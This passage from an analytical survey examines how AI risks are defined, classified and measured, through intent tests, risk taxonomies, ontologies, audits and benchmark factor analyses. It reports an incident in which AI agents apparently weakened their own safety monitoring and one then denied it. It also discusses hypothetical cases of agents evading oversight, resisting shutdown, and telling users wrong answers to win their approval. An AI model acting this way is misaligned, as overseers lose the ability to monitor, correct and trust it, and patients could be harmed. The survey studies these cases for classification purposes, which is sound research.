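E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with o guaranteed].

U is now the agent's own utility, and the probabilities are the agent's beliefs.

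In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 100, the garage is worth 60 to him, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gains him 40, and leaving it alone gains him nothing. If he were sure to get the money without a fire, he would do better to leave the garage alone and gain 100, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still gain him nothing and he would still do better to burn it, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

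Sometimes an agent acts for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone, so the full definition allows a set of intended outcomes. This must be the smallest sufficient set, to exclude side effects. The definition also counts the necessary steps towards a goal as intended. For example, a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee intends to stay on.

The definition separates the origins of the false dose quite well. If the patient were certain to receive an overdose anyway, a poisoner would have no reason to plant the document, so he intends the overdose. A system that confirms a nurse's wrong guess to win her approval would do just as well with the right dose if her approval were guaranteed. It intends the approval, and the overdose is a side effect. So a system can pursue a goal its developer didn't want and do serious harm without intending the harm. (The law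 is often stricter. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money can be guilty of murder even if the deaths were not his aim.)

Nobody can read a language model's beliefs and utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. A tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 said to call for help and not to self-treat. It recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. Because the guarantee of medical attention changed GPT-4's advice, the test implies that it had intended to get the user that attention.

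Another of their trials shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. The test requires a change that affects only the outcome in question, and with a language model almost any added sentence may affect something else. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit the definition, which describes an agent that adapts well to any change.

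### Informal divisions by cause

Most taxonomies sort causes by description, without a causal model. The MIT Causal Taxonomy, part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, uses three variables: entity (human or AI), intent (intentional or unintentional), and timing (before or after deployment). Each variable also has an "other" value for cases that are unclear or fit neither description.

In 2025, Google DeepMind proposed dividing risks into four areas. In misuse, a user gets the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the system does harm without realising it. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, with no single one at fault. This might happen if competing hospitals all cut the staff who used to check doses.

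| Why the dose was false | MIT entity | MIT intent | Google DeepMind's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model made a mistake | AI | Unintentional | Mistake |
| The user wanted a false answer | Human | Intentional | Misuse |
| A third party planted it | Human | Intentional | Unclear, since the user is innocent |
| The system sought approval | AI | Depends on what it expected | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what it knew |

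The MIT variables put the dishonest user and the third party in the same category, although a developer could ban the user but would have to filter documents to stop the third party. An analyst could also reasonably enter "AI" in both rows, because the assistant wrote the answer.

The last row is harder because definitions of intent differ. The MIT taxonomy counts a harm as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. Google DeepMind distinguishes misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. Ward and colleagues ask whether the outcome was a reason for acting. Bob expected to destroy Alice's car, but that wasn't his reason for acting, so the harm is intentional by the MIT criterion and unintentional by Ward's. Two analysts could have the same complete record of a case and still disagree about whether the harm was intentional.

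Schemes for AI agents, which use tools and take actions on a user's behalf, can avoid some of these problems by leaving intent out. *SafeAgent* (2025) uses a simulator to generate risky situations for agents and describes each situation by its outcome, trigger and scenario. For the planted dose, the outcome might be an overdose, the trigger the false figure in the document, and the scenario a nurse's question on a ward. An analyst can fill in all three without judging the assistant's intent.

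*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging whether agents acted safely, similarly assigns each unsafe case a risk source (8 categories), a failure mode (14) and a real-world harm (10). It sensibly separates these links in the causal chain to avoid the overlapping labels of flat lists, such as the one in *Design Behaviour Codes*. But annotators must pick one primary label for each link. If an overdose resulted from both a planted document and a missing safety check, they have to leave out one of the sources. This keeps the scores stable but loses information that someone investigating an accident would want.

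### An incident without an explanation

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that the company had no satisfying explanation.

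*SafeAgent*'s scheme easily classifies this incident, with weaker monitoring as the outcome, a routine instruction as the trigger and a coding task as the scenario. In MIT's scheme, the entity is AI, but the intent would have to be "other". In Google DeepMind's division, the incident could be a mistake or misalignment. Mistakes and misalignment call for very different responses, but *SafeAgent*'s scheme doesn't distinguish them, even though it fits the incident best.

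Ward's test at least suggests which experiments would help. Suppose there are three possible explanations: the agent switched off the alerts as a by-product of another edit, because they were slowing its work, or to avoid oversight. A tester could rerun the task with one fact changed to help distinguish between them.

| Explanation | If the alerts were already off | If the alerts could not slow the task |
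|---|---|---|
| By-product of another edit | Makes the same edit | Makes the same edit |
| Removing an obstacle | No longer acts | No longer acts |
| Avoiding oversight | No longer acts | Still switches them off |

Ward's definition counts a means to an end as intended, so the agent intended to switch off the alerts in both of the last two rows. Even a correct finding of "intentional" therefore wouldn't show whether the agent was impatient or evasive, and the tester needs the second experiment for that. As the explosives example shows, the result needs careful interpretation, because an agent that learns something new about its alerts might behave differently for that reason alone. The agent's denial doesn't settle the question either, because it could have been a lie or another error, and lying, as people usually define it, requires an intention to deceive.

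### Consistent and incoherent errors

If intent is so hard to establish, it might be better to measure something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias here means the part of the error that remains after averaging over the model's attempts, not unfairness toward social groups. Variance is the part due to differences between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are purely random.

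Suppose two assistants each get 20% of answers wrong on a ten-question test, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The first always fails the same two questions, so its answers never vary and its incoherence is 0. The second has a 20% chance of failing each question. For each question, its bias² is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its incoherence is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8, a difference that can't be seen from the average error rate.

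Hägele and colleagues applied this to science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are now old. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although accuracy was about the same, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, or even less so, on the hardest ones.

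They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is evidence about how models fail, and it has a practical use, since combining several attempts reduces incoherent errors. (An agent can't take a majority vote on an alert it has already switched off.)

But measuring incoherence can't establish intent. Hägele and colleagues treat errors dominated by bias as systematic misalignment, yet a model can be consistently wrong without pursuing a goal. If most of its training documents contained the same misprint, it might recommend a false dose of 50 milligrams every time. It might also do so every time if a planted document gave that dose, if a user asked for a false answer, or if it was trying to win approval. The error can therefore have an incoherence of 0 in all four cases.

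An agent with a consistent goal can also appear incoherent. For example, an agent trying to avoid oversight might switch off the alerts in one attempt and edit the logs in another. A tester would find this behaviour incoherent if she scored the method, but consistent if she scored whether anyone could still monitor the agent. The measure also requires a right answer, because bias is the distance from that answer. For open-ended safety questions, which had no right answer, Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the responses varied.

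It would still be worth rerunning an incident like OpenAI's 30 times. If the agent weakened the monitoring every time, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be a careless edit, an obstacle or an attempt to avoid oversight. If it did so only once, its incoherence would be about 0.97, which would look like an accident. Yet an agent that tries to escape monitoring once in 30 tasks may be more dangerous than one that deletes the wrong file every time, partly because its developer is less likely to catch it in testing.

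## Catalogues of harms and whether their categories are distinct

An analyst who can't establish why an assistant gave a false dose can still record what kind of damage it did. Researchers have published many lists of AI risks that could help, but the same word can mean different things in different lists. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) combines 74 lists in one database, the MIT AI Risk Repository, to make them easier to compare.

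### Seventy-four lists in one

Their searches found 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these with software that learned which records were likely to be relevant, read 91 in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations added another 31. From these 74 documents they extracted 1,725 risks, mostly in the original wording. MIT Sloan described an earlier version with 777 risks from 43 documents.

For their categories, they started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. It has six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Slattery and colleagues sorted risks from the database into these areas, changed the categories when something didn't fit, and repeated the process until every relevant risk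 had a place. The most common misfits were faults in AI systems themselves, security weaknesses, and failures of governance. The result, called the Domain Taxonomy, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. (The repository's Causal Taxonomy covers the same risks.)

| Domain | Number of subdomains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
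| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competitive dynamics |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness |

The repository is a good way to find omitted risks. On average, the original lists cover only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in 7% of the lists, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%. A hospital that went through all 24 subdomains before buying an AI assistant would probably find a risk it had missed.

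### Causes, mechanisms and harms side by side

The Domain Taxonomy, like the list in *Design Behaviour Codes*, mixes different kinds of thing, which makes it a poor basis for counting risks. Its sixth domain includes both "Environmental harm", which is a harm, and "Competitive dynamics", which is a cause. According to the definition of "Competitive dynamics", developers in a race are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems, but such systems have their own entry in the seventh domain, "Lack of capability or robustness". That domain also includes "Lack of transparency or interpretability", a property of a system that may injure nobody but makes errors harder to find.

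The lists that went into the repository have the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a list that classes privacy leakage, hallucinations and value misalignment as inherent risks of language models, and toxicity and jailbreaking as malicious use. A privacy leak is a harm, a hallucination is a false output, and misaligned values might cause either. The malicious use category also mixes a property of a reply, toxicity, with a way to get a reply, jailbreaking.

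A false dose from the hospital's assistant therefore fits several subdomains. It is false information, the nurse who trusted it relied on the assistant too much, and the assistant lacked capability. If someone planted the dose in a document, they also attacked the system's security. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains overlap and entered each risk under the most relevant one. This prevents double counting within the database, but each choice depends on the judgement of one coder, who discussed it with the team where necessary. The team hasn't yet tested whether independent users would choose the same categories.

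Some evidence suggests that users struggle with these categories. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, asked 26 workers to each classify five risks from AI agents in the workplace. When they used the Domain Taxonomy, 52% of their answers were the seventh domain. A family doctor objected that, for a wrong prescription, it emphasised the technical failure over the danger to the patient. La Malfa and colleagues were also testing their own competing taxonomy, the only one of the three made specifically for workplace agents. Still, a category that covers about half of the answers isn't very informative.

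IBM's catalogue, described in *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), is more consistent. It sorts risks by where they originate: a model's inputs, its inference (the step in which it produces a reply), its outputs, or something non-technical. But its entry for hallucination lists two "related risks" from other catalogues, confabulation and overreliance. Confabulation is another word for hallucination, whereas overreliance is something users do. For a program to follow these links correctly, someone has to state what kind of relation each one represents.

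### Risks that a computer can query

In logic, a description is formal if it is written in a language with fixed rules, so that a program can check it and draw conclusions from it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two formal vocabularies. AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, has 56 classes, such as "AI system" and "risk", and 61 relations between members of those classes, such as "has risk". VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, adds 402 more specific classes, including 118 purposes for AI systems and 44 sources of risk.

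AIRO separates risk sources, consequences and impacts, which the lists mix. A risk source is something that could give rise to a risk. A consequence is the direct outcome, and an impact is what that outcome does to people, society or the environment. If an assistant repeats a wrong dose that someone planted in a document, the document might be the risk source, the wrong treatment the consequence and the patient's injury the impact.

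One of Golpayegani and colleagues' examples is Proctify, a fictional program that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. They describe it in short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The table gives some of these in plain English.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Proctify | is an | AI system |
| Proctify | is applied within the domain of | education |
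| Proctify | has the purpose of | detecting prohibited behaviour during a test |
| Proctify | has as its subject | student |
| Proctify | has the risk of | inaccuracy for darker skin |
| Proctify | has the risk control of | bias testing |

If every developer described its systems this way, a regulator could search for all the systems that monitor students and have a recorded risk of inaccuracy. The classes in VAIR form a hierarchy, so a search for a broad class can also find the narrower classes within it. Golpayegani and colleagues have also written rules that check descriptions against the EU AI Act's prohibited and high-risk uses. Proctify would probably count as high-risk. Other queries compile the documentation that the Act requires.

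Golpayegani and colleagues also encoded two real systems, including Uber's facial-recognition check on its drivers. Drivers lost their contracts if the system failed to recognise them twice in a row, and its mistakes particularly affected ethnic minorities. The team acknowledges that three examples are too few to show that the vocabulary can describe every system, but researchers at IBM and Nokia Bell Labs have reused its work.

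A program can check whether these statements are consistent, but consistency doesn't show that the categories are distinct. Two classes are disjoint if nothing can belong to both, and a program will reject a record that puts something in two classes declared disjoint. Golpayegani and colleagues did not declare some classes disjoint because those classes can share members. This is reasonable, since the consequence of one risk may be the source of another, but the program won't report an error when those classes overlap.

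Consistent labels also don't provide probabilities or losses. AIRO has places for likelihood and severity, but someone has to find the values. Suppose one exam program wrongly reports one in 20 students with darker skin, and another wrongly reports one in 2,000. The "has the risk of" statement is the same for both, so a search for that risk returns both programs but can't show which is worse. The MIT repository has the same limitation, because it doesn't record how likely or severe its risks are.

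### From a label to a measurement

Eticas, a company that sells audits of AI systems, has tried to turn risk labels into things that can be measured. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) defines a risk as an abstract harm and a mechanism as a way that harm can come about. It treats causes as separate from both. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise catalogues for listing "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" together, although an auditor would test for dataset bias as a mechanism, measure discriminatory outcomes and recommend changes to the team.

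Their worked example is the leakage of personal information, which can happen through different mechanisms. In disclosure, someone enters personal data into a conversation and the model later reveals it to someone else. In memorisation, the model repeats personal data from its training. The measure for disclosure is

disclosure rate = trials in which the data appear in the reply / all trials.

The test used email addresses and put increasing pressure on the model by adding examples of disclosure to the prompt.

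| Examples of disclosure in the prompt | Disclosure rate | Eticas's severity score, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

These results come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark from 2023, and concern GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. They illustrate the method but don't show how current models behave.

The model gets the worst possible grade, E, because Eticas grades by the highest severity score in any test. The average disclosure rate, 45%, would hide that the model resisted a plain request but failed under mild pressure. An auditor who tried only the plain request would have reported no leaks. Eticas also records whether the problem is isolated or widespread, and labels this one "systemic" because two of the three tests scored 3 or more.

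If auditors grade a model by its peak, however, another test can make the grade worse but never better, so a model that faces ten attacks is at a disadvantage against one that faces three. Grades are comparable only if auditors use the same tests. An average would also depend on which tests they chose, but at least another test could make it better or worse.

Eticas's severity scores mostly measure how often a harm occurs. Disclosure scores a 5 from a rate of 60%, however sensitive the information, although auditors may raise the score in regulated settings, where a single leak can be serious. Memorisation scores a 5 from 30%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues justify the difference by arguing that in disclosure, the user entered the data and has some awareness of the exposure. The frequency thresholds therefore include a judgement about how bad each kind of leak is. The researchers describe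 the published thresholds as a first attempt and keep most of the others private, so outsiders can't check whether an E for privacy is as bad as an E for bias.

Eticas splits a risk in two if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges two risks if auditors would always test them together. This rule is clearer than what most catalogues offer, but it makes the number of categories depend on how auditors work. Applied strictly, it might even split privacy, since disclosure and memorisation have different tests, data and thresholds. The ten top-level categories also mix different kinds of thing. "Privacy and Confidentiality" names a fairly clear harm, "Agentic AI" is a type of system, and "Organisational Readiness" is a condition of the organisation that uses the system.

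### Definitions that don't overlap

La Malfa and colleagues tested whether the categories in their workplace taxonomy were distinct. To build the taxonomy, they had GPT-4o mini generate 8,356 risk scenarios from descriptions of 2,078 job tasks, and added 233 documented incidents and failures. They sorted these into an existing taxonomy of generative-AI risks and extended it where scenarios didn't fit. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

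They first checked how much vocabulary the categories shared. They scored the similarity of the categories' names and definitions from 0 to 1, giving more weight to distinctive words, and found a mean of 0.01. They also calculated the share of words that each pair of subcategories had in common. Of the 946 pairs among the 44 subcategories, 99.9% were below 0.30, the threshold for overlap, so only about one pair was above it.

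Two definitions can use different words for the same thing, such as "skill erosion" and "deskilling". For the second check, La Malfa and colleagues used a language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The mean similarity between categories was 0.24. They interpret this as limited overlap, but a few near-duplicates would barely raise the mean. If 100 of the 105 pairs among fifteen categories had a similarity of 0.24 and the other five had 0.95, the mean would be only 0.27.

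Categories can also apply to the same case even when their definitions have almost no words or meaning in common. Suppose an agent recommends the wrong drug, a patient is injured, and the hospital pays damages. These steps fit the taxonomy's categories "Erroneous actions", "Physical risks" and "Financial losses", respectively. A better test would be to give the same scenarios to several people and see how often they chose the same category. The workers found La Malfa and colleagues' taxonomy slightly easier to use than the one it extended (5.75 against 5.46 out of 7), but people can find categories easy to use and still disagree about where a case belongs.

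### Discriminant validity

Another approach is to measure risks in many models and see whether the scores differ. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) describes discriminant validity as evidence that a framework's dimensions measure things that don't overlap. The usual test requires measuring each thing by at least two methods. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomics, sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria for this test. Two measures of the same thing should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other things, even those that use the same method.

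Suppose a tester scores 50 models on privacy and bias, once with direct questions and once with realistic tasks. The two sets of privacy scores have a correlation of 0.7, as do the two sets of bias scores. If the privacy and bias scores from direct questions have a correlation of 0.3, that is evidence that privacy and bias are distinct. If that correlation is 0.9, the direct questions may mostly measure something other than privacy or bias, such as how readily a model declines to answer.

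Even a correlation of 0.9 wouldn't prove that the two risks are the same, because both might depend on a third factor, such as how much a developer spends on training. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a rank correlation of 0.71 between models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and how well they told safe from unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, although these are different abilities. Correlated risks could also cause different harms. If models that leak addresses also tend to stereotype nurses, people whose addresses leak still suffer a different harm from people who face stereotypes.

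A small sample can also produce a correlation by chance. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour as harmless and not carrying out harmful tasks, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

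A low correlation isn't conclusive either, because a score may not measure what its name suggests. Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, the test of harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm's safety score is 1 minus the share of a harmful task that the model completes, so a weak model that tries the task and fails gets a better safety score than a capable one that succeeds.

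### How many dimensions safety has

Factor analysis is a method for finding whether a few hidden variables could explain the correlations among many scores. In the largest analysis of this kind for language-model safety, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with the formula

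P(good response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of a good response. If its ability is 2 points higher, the chance is 88% when a = 1 and 98% when a = 2.

They then applied factor analysis to the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. Two explained 69%, and three explained 77% with a good fit. This is fairly strong evidence against a single quantity called "safety". (One version of the test for the number of factors supported two instead of three.)

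The table shows which benchmarks belong to each factor and how each group scores replies.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring programs |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A program matches strings of text |

The first and third factors have a correlation of 0.65, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat them as separate because only the first involves a trade-off with refusing harmless requests. This is a good reason, because a correlation alone doesn't determine whether two factors are distinct.

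But the three factors may partly reflect differences between scorers, because they exactly match the three kinds of scoring in the last column. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, like HarmBench, test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet neither belongs to HarmBench's factor. Campbell and Fiske's test is meant to detect this kind of effect. Applying it here would require scoring each benchmark's replies with more than one method.

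In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) conclude nearly the opposite, that safety is mostly one-dimensional. They gave 61 model configurations harmful requests of 18 kinds in ten languages. The first factor accounted for 7.37 times as much of the variation as the second, so a model that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. On a second dataset, the ratio was only 3.31, close to their minimum of 3, and they call this borderline.

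The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether models refuse harmful requests, using one judge for every reply, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also measured truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests. A single factor is much more likely when every question tests the same behaviour. The 61 configurations were also only 16 models run with different sampling settings, so they provide less independent evidence than 61 separate models would.

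Factor analysis can't count kinds of harm, because benchmark scores can be strongly correlated even when the harms differ. OR-Bench-Hard measures whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous. Its scores correlate at −0.67 to −0.77 with those of HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because strict models refuse too much and permissive ones too little. Factor analysis therefore treats refusing too much and refusing too little as opposite ends of one dimension. But instructions for making a poison and an unnecessary refusal to explain a drug's side effects harm different people in different ways. Similarly, even if models refuse requests about theft and about weapons through one shared mechanism, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, stealing a bicycle and setting off a bomb cause different kinds of damage.

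### What happens when a defence changes one score

Correlations between models show which scores tend to go together. To find out whether they can come apart, one can change a model and measure it again. Meng and colleagues' comparison of models before and after a defence, which used a method they call CrossRiskEval, is useful for this. They measured three risks in each of three areas:

- safety: toxic output, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones;
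- fairness: failing to recognise stereotypes, agreeing with them, and answering questions that contain them;
- privacy: disagreeing with people about what is private, answering direct requests for private data, and revealing memorised email addresses.

Meng and colleagues trained 18 of the 32 defended models by applying six defences to three base models. The other 14 were public models from the defences' developers. The team ran every test five times before and after the defence, with matching random seeds, and called a change significant if its p-value was below 0.05. They left out comparisons in which the risk was already very low before the defence.

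The defences significantly increased an untargeted risk in 83 of the 166 comparisons and decreased one in 45. If they had no side effects, only about 8 comparisons would be significant by chance. But the five runs reuse the same prompts, so the tests don't show whether other prompts would give the same results.

The 83 increases are good evidence that the scores measure different things. If the targeted risk and the other risk were the same quantity, a defence that lowered one would lower the other. The 45 decreases don't show that the two risks are the same, since a single change to a model can affect two different properties.

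The effects also depended on which risk the defence targeted. Among the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained, fairness defences increased a privacy risk in 14 of 17 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Privacy defences increased a fairness risk in 5 of 15 comparisons and reduced it in 6. A correlation between two scores is the same in either direction, so it couldn't have revealed this difference. The effects also varied with the base model. DPO, a safety defence, worsened a small Llama model's judgement of what is private by 28.3% but improved a larger one's by 8.9%.

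Some of these changes might come from extra training of any kind. To check this, Meng and colleagues took four cases where a defence had increased another risk, and trained models on school mathematics for as long as the defence had taken. The mathematics training reduced the risk in two cases. In the other two, it increased the risk by less than the defence had (10.1% compared with 35.7%, and 19.9% compared with 56.3%). So the defences probably caused most of the increase in these cases.

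Distinct risks can still depend on the same parts of a model. Meng and colleagues studied cases where training a model to defend against one risk increased another. They looked for neurons (small units inside the model) whose activity affected the two risks in opposite ways, then repeated the training without directly changing those neurons. In five selected cases, this removed between 35% and 196% of the increase in the second risk while still meeting the target for the first. A figure above 100% means that the second risk ended up lower than before the defence.

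Scores within a single area also moved in opposite directions. One safety defence made the small Llama model 31.4% less likely to answer direct requests for private data, but increased its leakage of memorised email addresses by 13.0%. If scores that can move in opposite directions measure different risks, "privacy" is at least two risks. But under this standard there is no obvious place to stop dividing, because a defence can also improve a model's answer to one question about private data and worsen its answer to the next. An analyst needs another reason to stop, such as Eticas's rule about methods of testing, or the fact that two failures have the same remedy.

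## What a general formalism would have to contain

Remedies distinguish risks better than test scores do. If the people responsible for a system would fix two failures the same way, there is little reason to separate them. To apply this rule, an analyst has to record enough about each failure to know what would fix it. Each existing definition covers only part of this information. Adversarial risk includes who chose the input, decision risk includes whether the system answered, and causal definitions of harm include what would have happened otherwise.

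The formalism below combines these parts into a synthesis of the definitions discussed so far. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tried it on real incidents.

### The parts of a risk statement

A full statement of a risk has nine parts.

| Part | Symbol | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| System | S | The assistant, its drug database and the pharmacist who checks its answers |
| Situations | P | Dose questions from nurses on one ward |
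| Who chooses the inputs | c | Nurses, and nobody tampers |
| Actions | a | An answer, an abstention, a question to the nurse, or a series of steps with tools |
| Outcome | o | What happens to the patient |
| Loss | ℓ | 10 for an injury that heals, 1,000 for a lasting one |
| Who bears the loss | j | The patient |
| Comparison case | b | The same ward without the assistant |
| Aggregation rule | ρ | The average over all questions |

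In one line,

risk = ρ[ℓⱼ(x′, a, o; b)].

A situation x comes from P. It includes the text, facts about the people involved, and the right answer if there is one. The chooser c turns x into x′, the input the system receives. If nobody tampers, x′ = x. The system takes the actions a, and the outcome o follows. The function ℓⱼ gives the loss to party j, compared with b where a comparison matters, and ρ combines all the losses into one number.

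A general formalism would have to describe the system in which a model is deployed as well as the model itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a deployment by its model, its method of building prompts, the data it can reach, its tools, its authority to act, and human oversight. The same model can be fairly safe in a hospital where it only answers questions and dangerous in one where it can change prescriptions.

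The result also depends on whose loss is counted. With the invented figures from the first section, the hospital assistant's expected damage was 0.118 per question. Patients bear 0.109 of this, and the other 0.009 is the time pharmacists lose catching errors.

A risk type specifies some of the nine parts and leaves the rest open. "Overdose by a factor of ten or more" specifies the outcome but not which system caused it, on which ward, or whether anyone tampered with the input. Two types exclude each other if they give the same part incompatible values, such as "an attacker chose the input" and "nobody tampered with it". Otherwise, one case may belong to both.

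### The existing definitions in this notation

Let dr be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, as before. Let u be 1 if the question has a right answer, and v be 1 if the model's choice is right, whether or not the system gives it.

| Risk | Situations | Who chooses | Loss is 1 if | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Usual questions | An attacker, who picks the worst x′ in A(x) | the answer is wrong | None | Average |
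| Group | Usual questions, with each person's group | Nobody tampers | the answer is wrong | For a gap, another group | Average in each group, then the largest or the difference |
| Shift | A new distribution Q | Nobody tampers | the answer is wrong | None | Average |
| Decision | Questions with and without a right answer | Nobody tampers | dr ≠ u | None | Average |
| Composite | Questions with exactly one right answer | Nobody tampers | dr ≠ v | The answer the system would have given | Average |

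None of the five specifies who bears the loss. They also cover only the answer, not its effects on anyone afterwards, so they measure failure rather than harm.

Composite risk is the only kind of risk here whose loss can depend on an answer that nobody received. Causal definitions of harm also depend on what would have happened otherwise, although Shen and Kejriwal define composite risk without mentioning causes.

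### Four requirements

A general formalism should have a place for every failure, because analysts tend to ignore failures that don't fit. It is easy to meet this requirement nominally by allowing "other" or "unknown" for each part, as Kaplan and Garrick did with the last line of their table. But the formalism isn't much use if half the cases end up under "other", so analysts should report the share of cases that do.

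A general formalism should also separate two cases if anyone responsible for addressing them would treat them differently, because the remedy depends on who is responding. For example, if someone plants a false dose in a document, the developer might train the model to distrust documents, while the hospital might restrict who can edit them.

Someone must be able to estimate each quantity, or nobody can compare two systems by it. This includes knowing how reliable the judge is. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Risk and Calibration for Governance in Diffusion Foundation Models*, give the relation

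measured rate = (1 − α − β) × true rate + α,

where α is the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags and β is the share of harmful ones it misses. If α and β are the same for two systems and add up to less than 1, the measured rates rank the systems correctly. If they differ, the ranking can reverse. Suppose one system has a true rate of 10% and the judge has α = 15% and β = 10% on its outputs. The measured rate is 22.5%. A second system with a true rate of 15%, on which the judge has α = 2% and β = 10%, gets 15.2% and looks safer.

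Finally, overlaps should be explicit, so that nobody counts one incident several times.

These requirements conflict. Separating cases by remedy creates more categories, which leaves less data for estimating each one.

### Facets and exclusive boxes

A faceted taxonomy gives each case a value on each of several variables, instead of putting it in exactly one category. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues for a faceted taxonomy of AI agent failures. It criticises existing lists for treating prompt injection and unauthorised access as parallel categories, although prompt injection is a source of risk and unauthorised access is a possible consequence of it. It classifies failures by risk source, failure mode and real-world harm, the same three variables that *ATBench* uses.

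In one *ATBench* case, an agent removes something without confirmation, which queues a job to unassign 14 tickets. The source is an inherent failure of the agent, the failure mode is an unconfirmed or over-privileged action, and the harm is to security and system integrity. A developer could group this case with others that have the same source, and an insurer could group it with others that cause the same harm.

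Eight sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms make 32 labels, which describe 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations. If each case has one value per variable, the combinations are mutually exclusive, so their counts add up as they would with boxes. Facets therefore keep the main advantage of boxes and also let cases be grouped in more than one way.

They still require judgement. *AgentDoG* itself treats unauthorised access as a real-world harm in its introduction and as a way an agent behaves in its taxonomy section.

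Some cases also need two values for the same variable. Suppose that, of 100 overdoses, a planted document contributed to 60, a missing safety check to 70, and both to 30. The counts by source add up to 130. An analyst who assigned each case one primary source would get a total of 100, but would lose the information that 30 cases had both sources and that fixing either one might have prevented them. It's better to record both sources and report the overlap.

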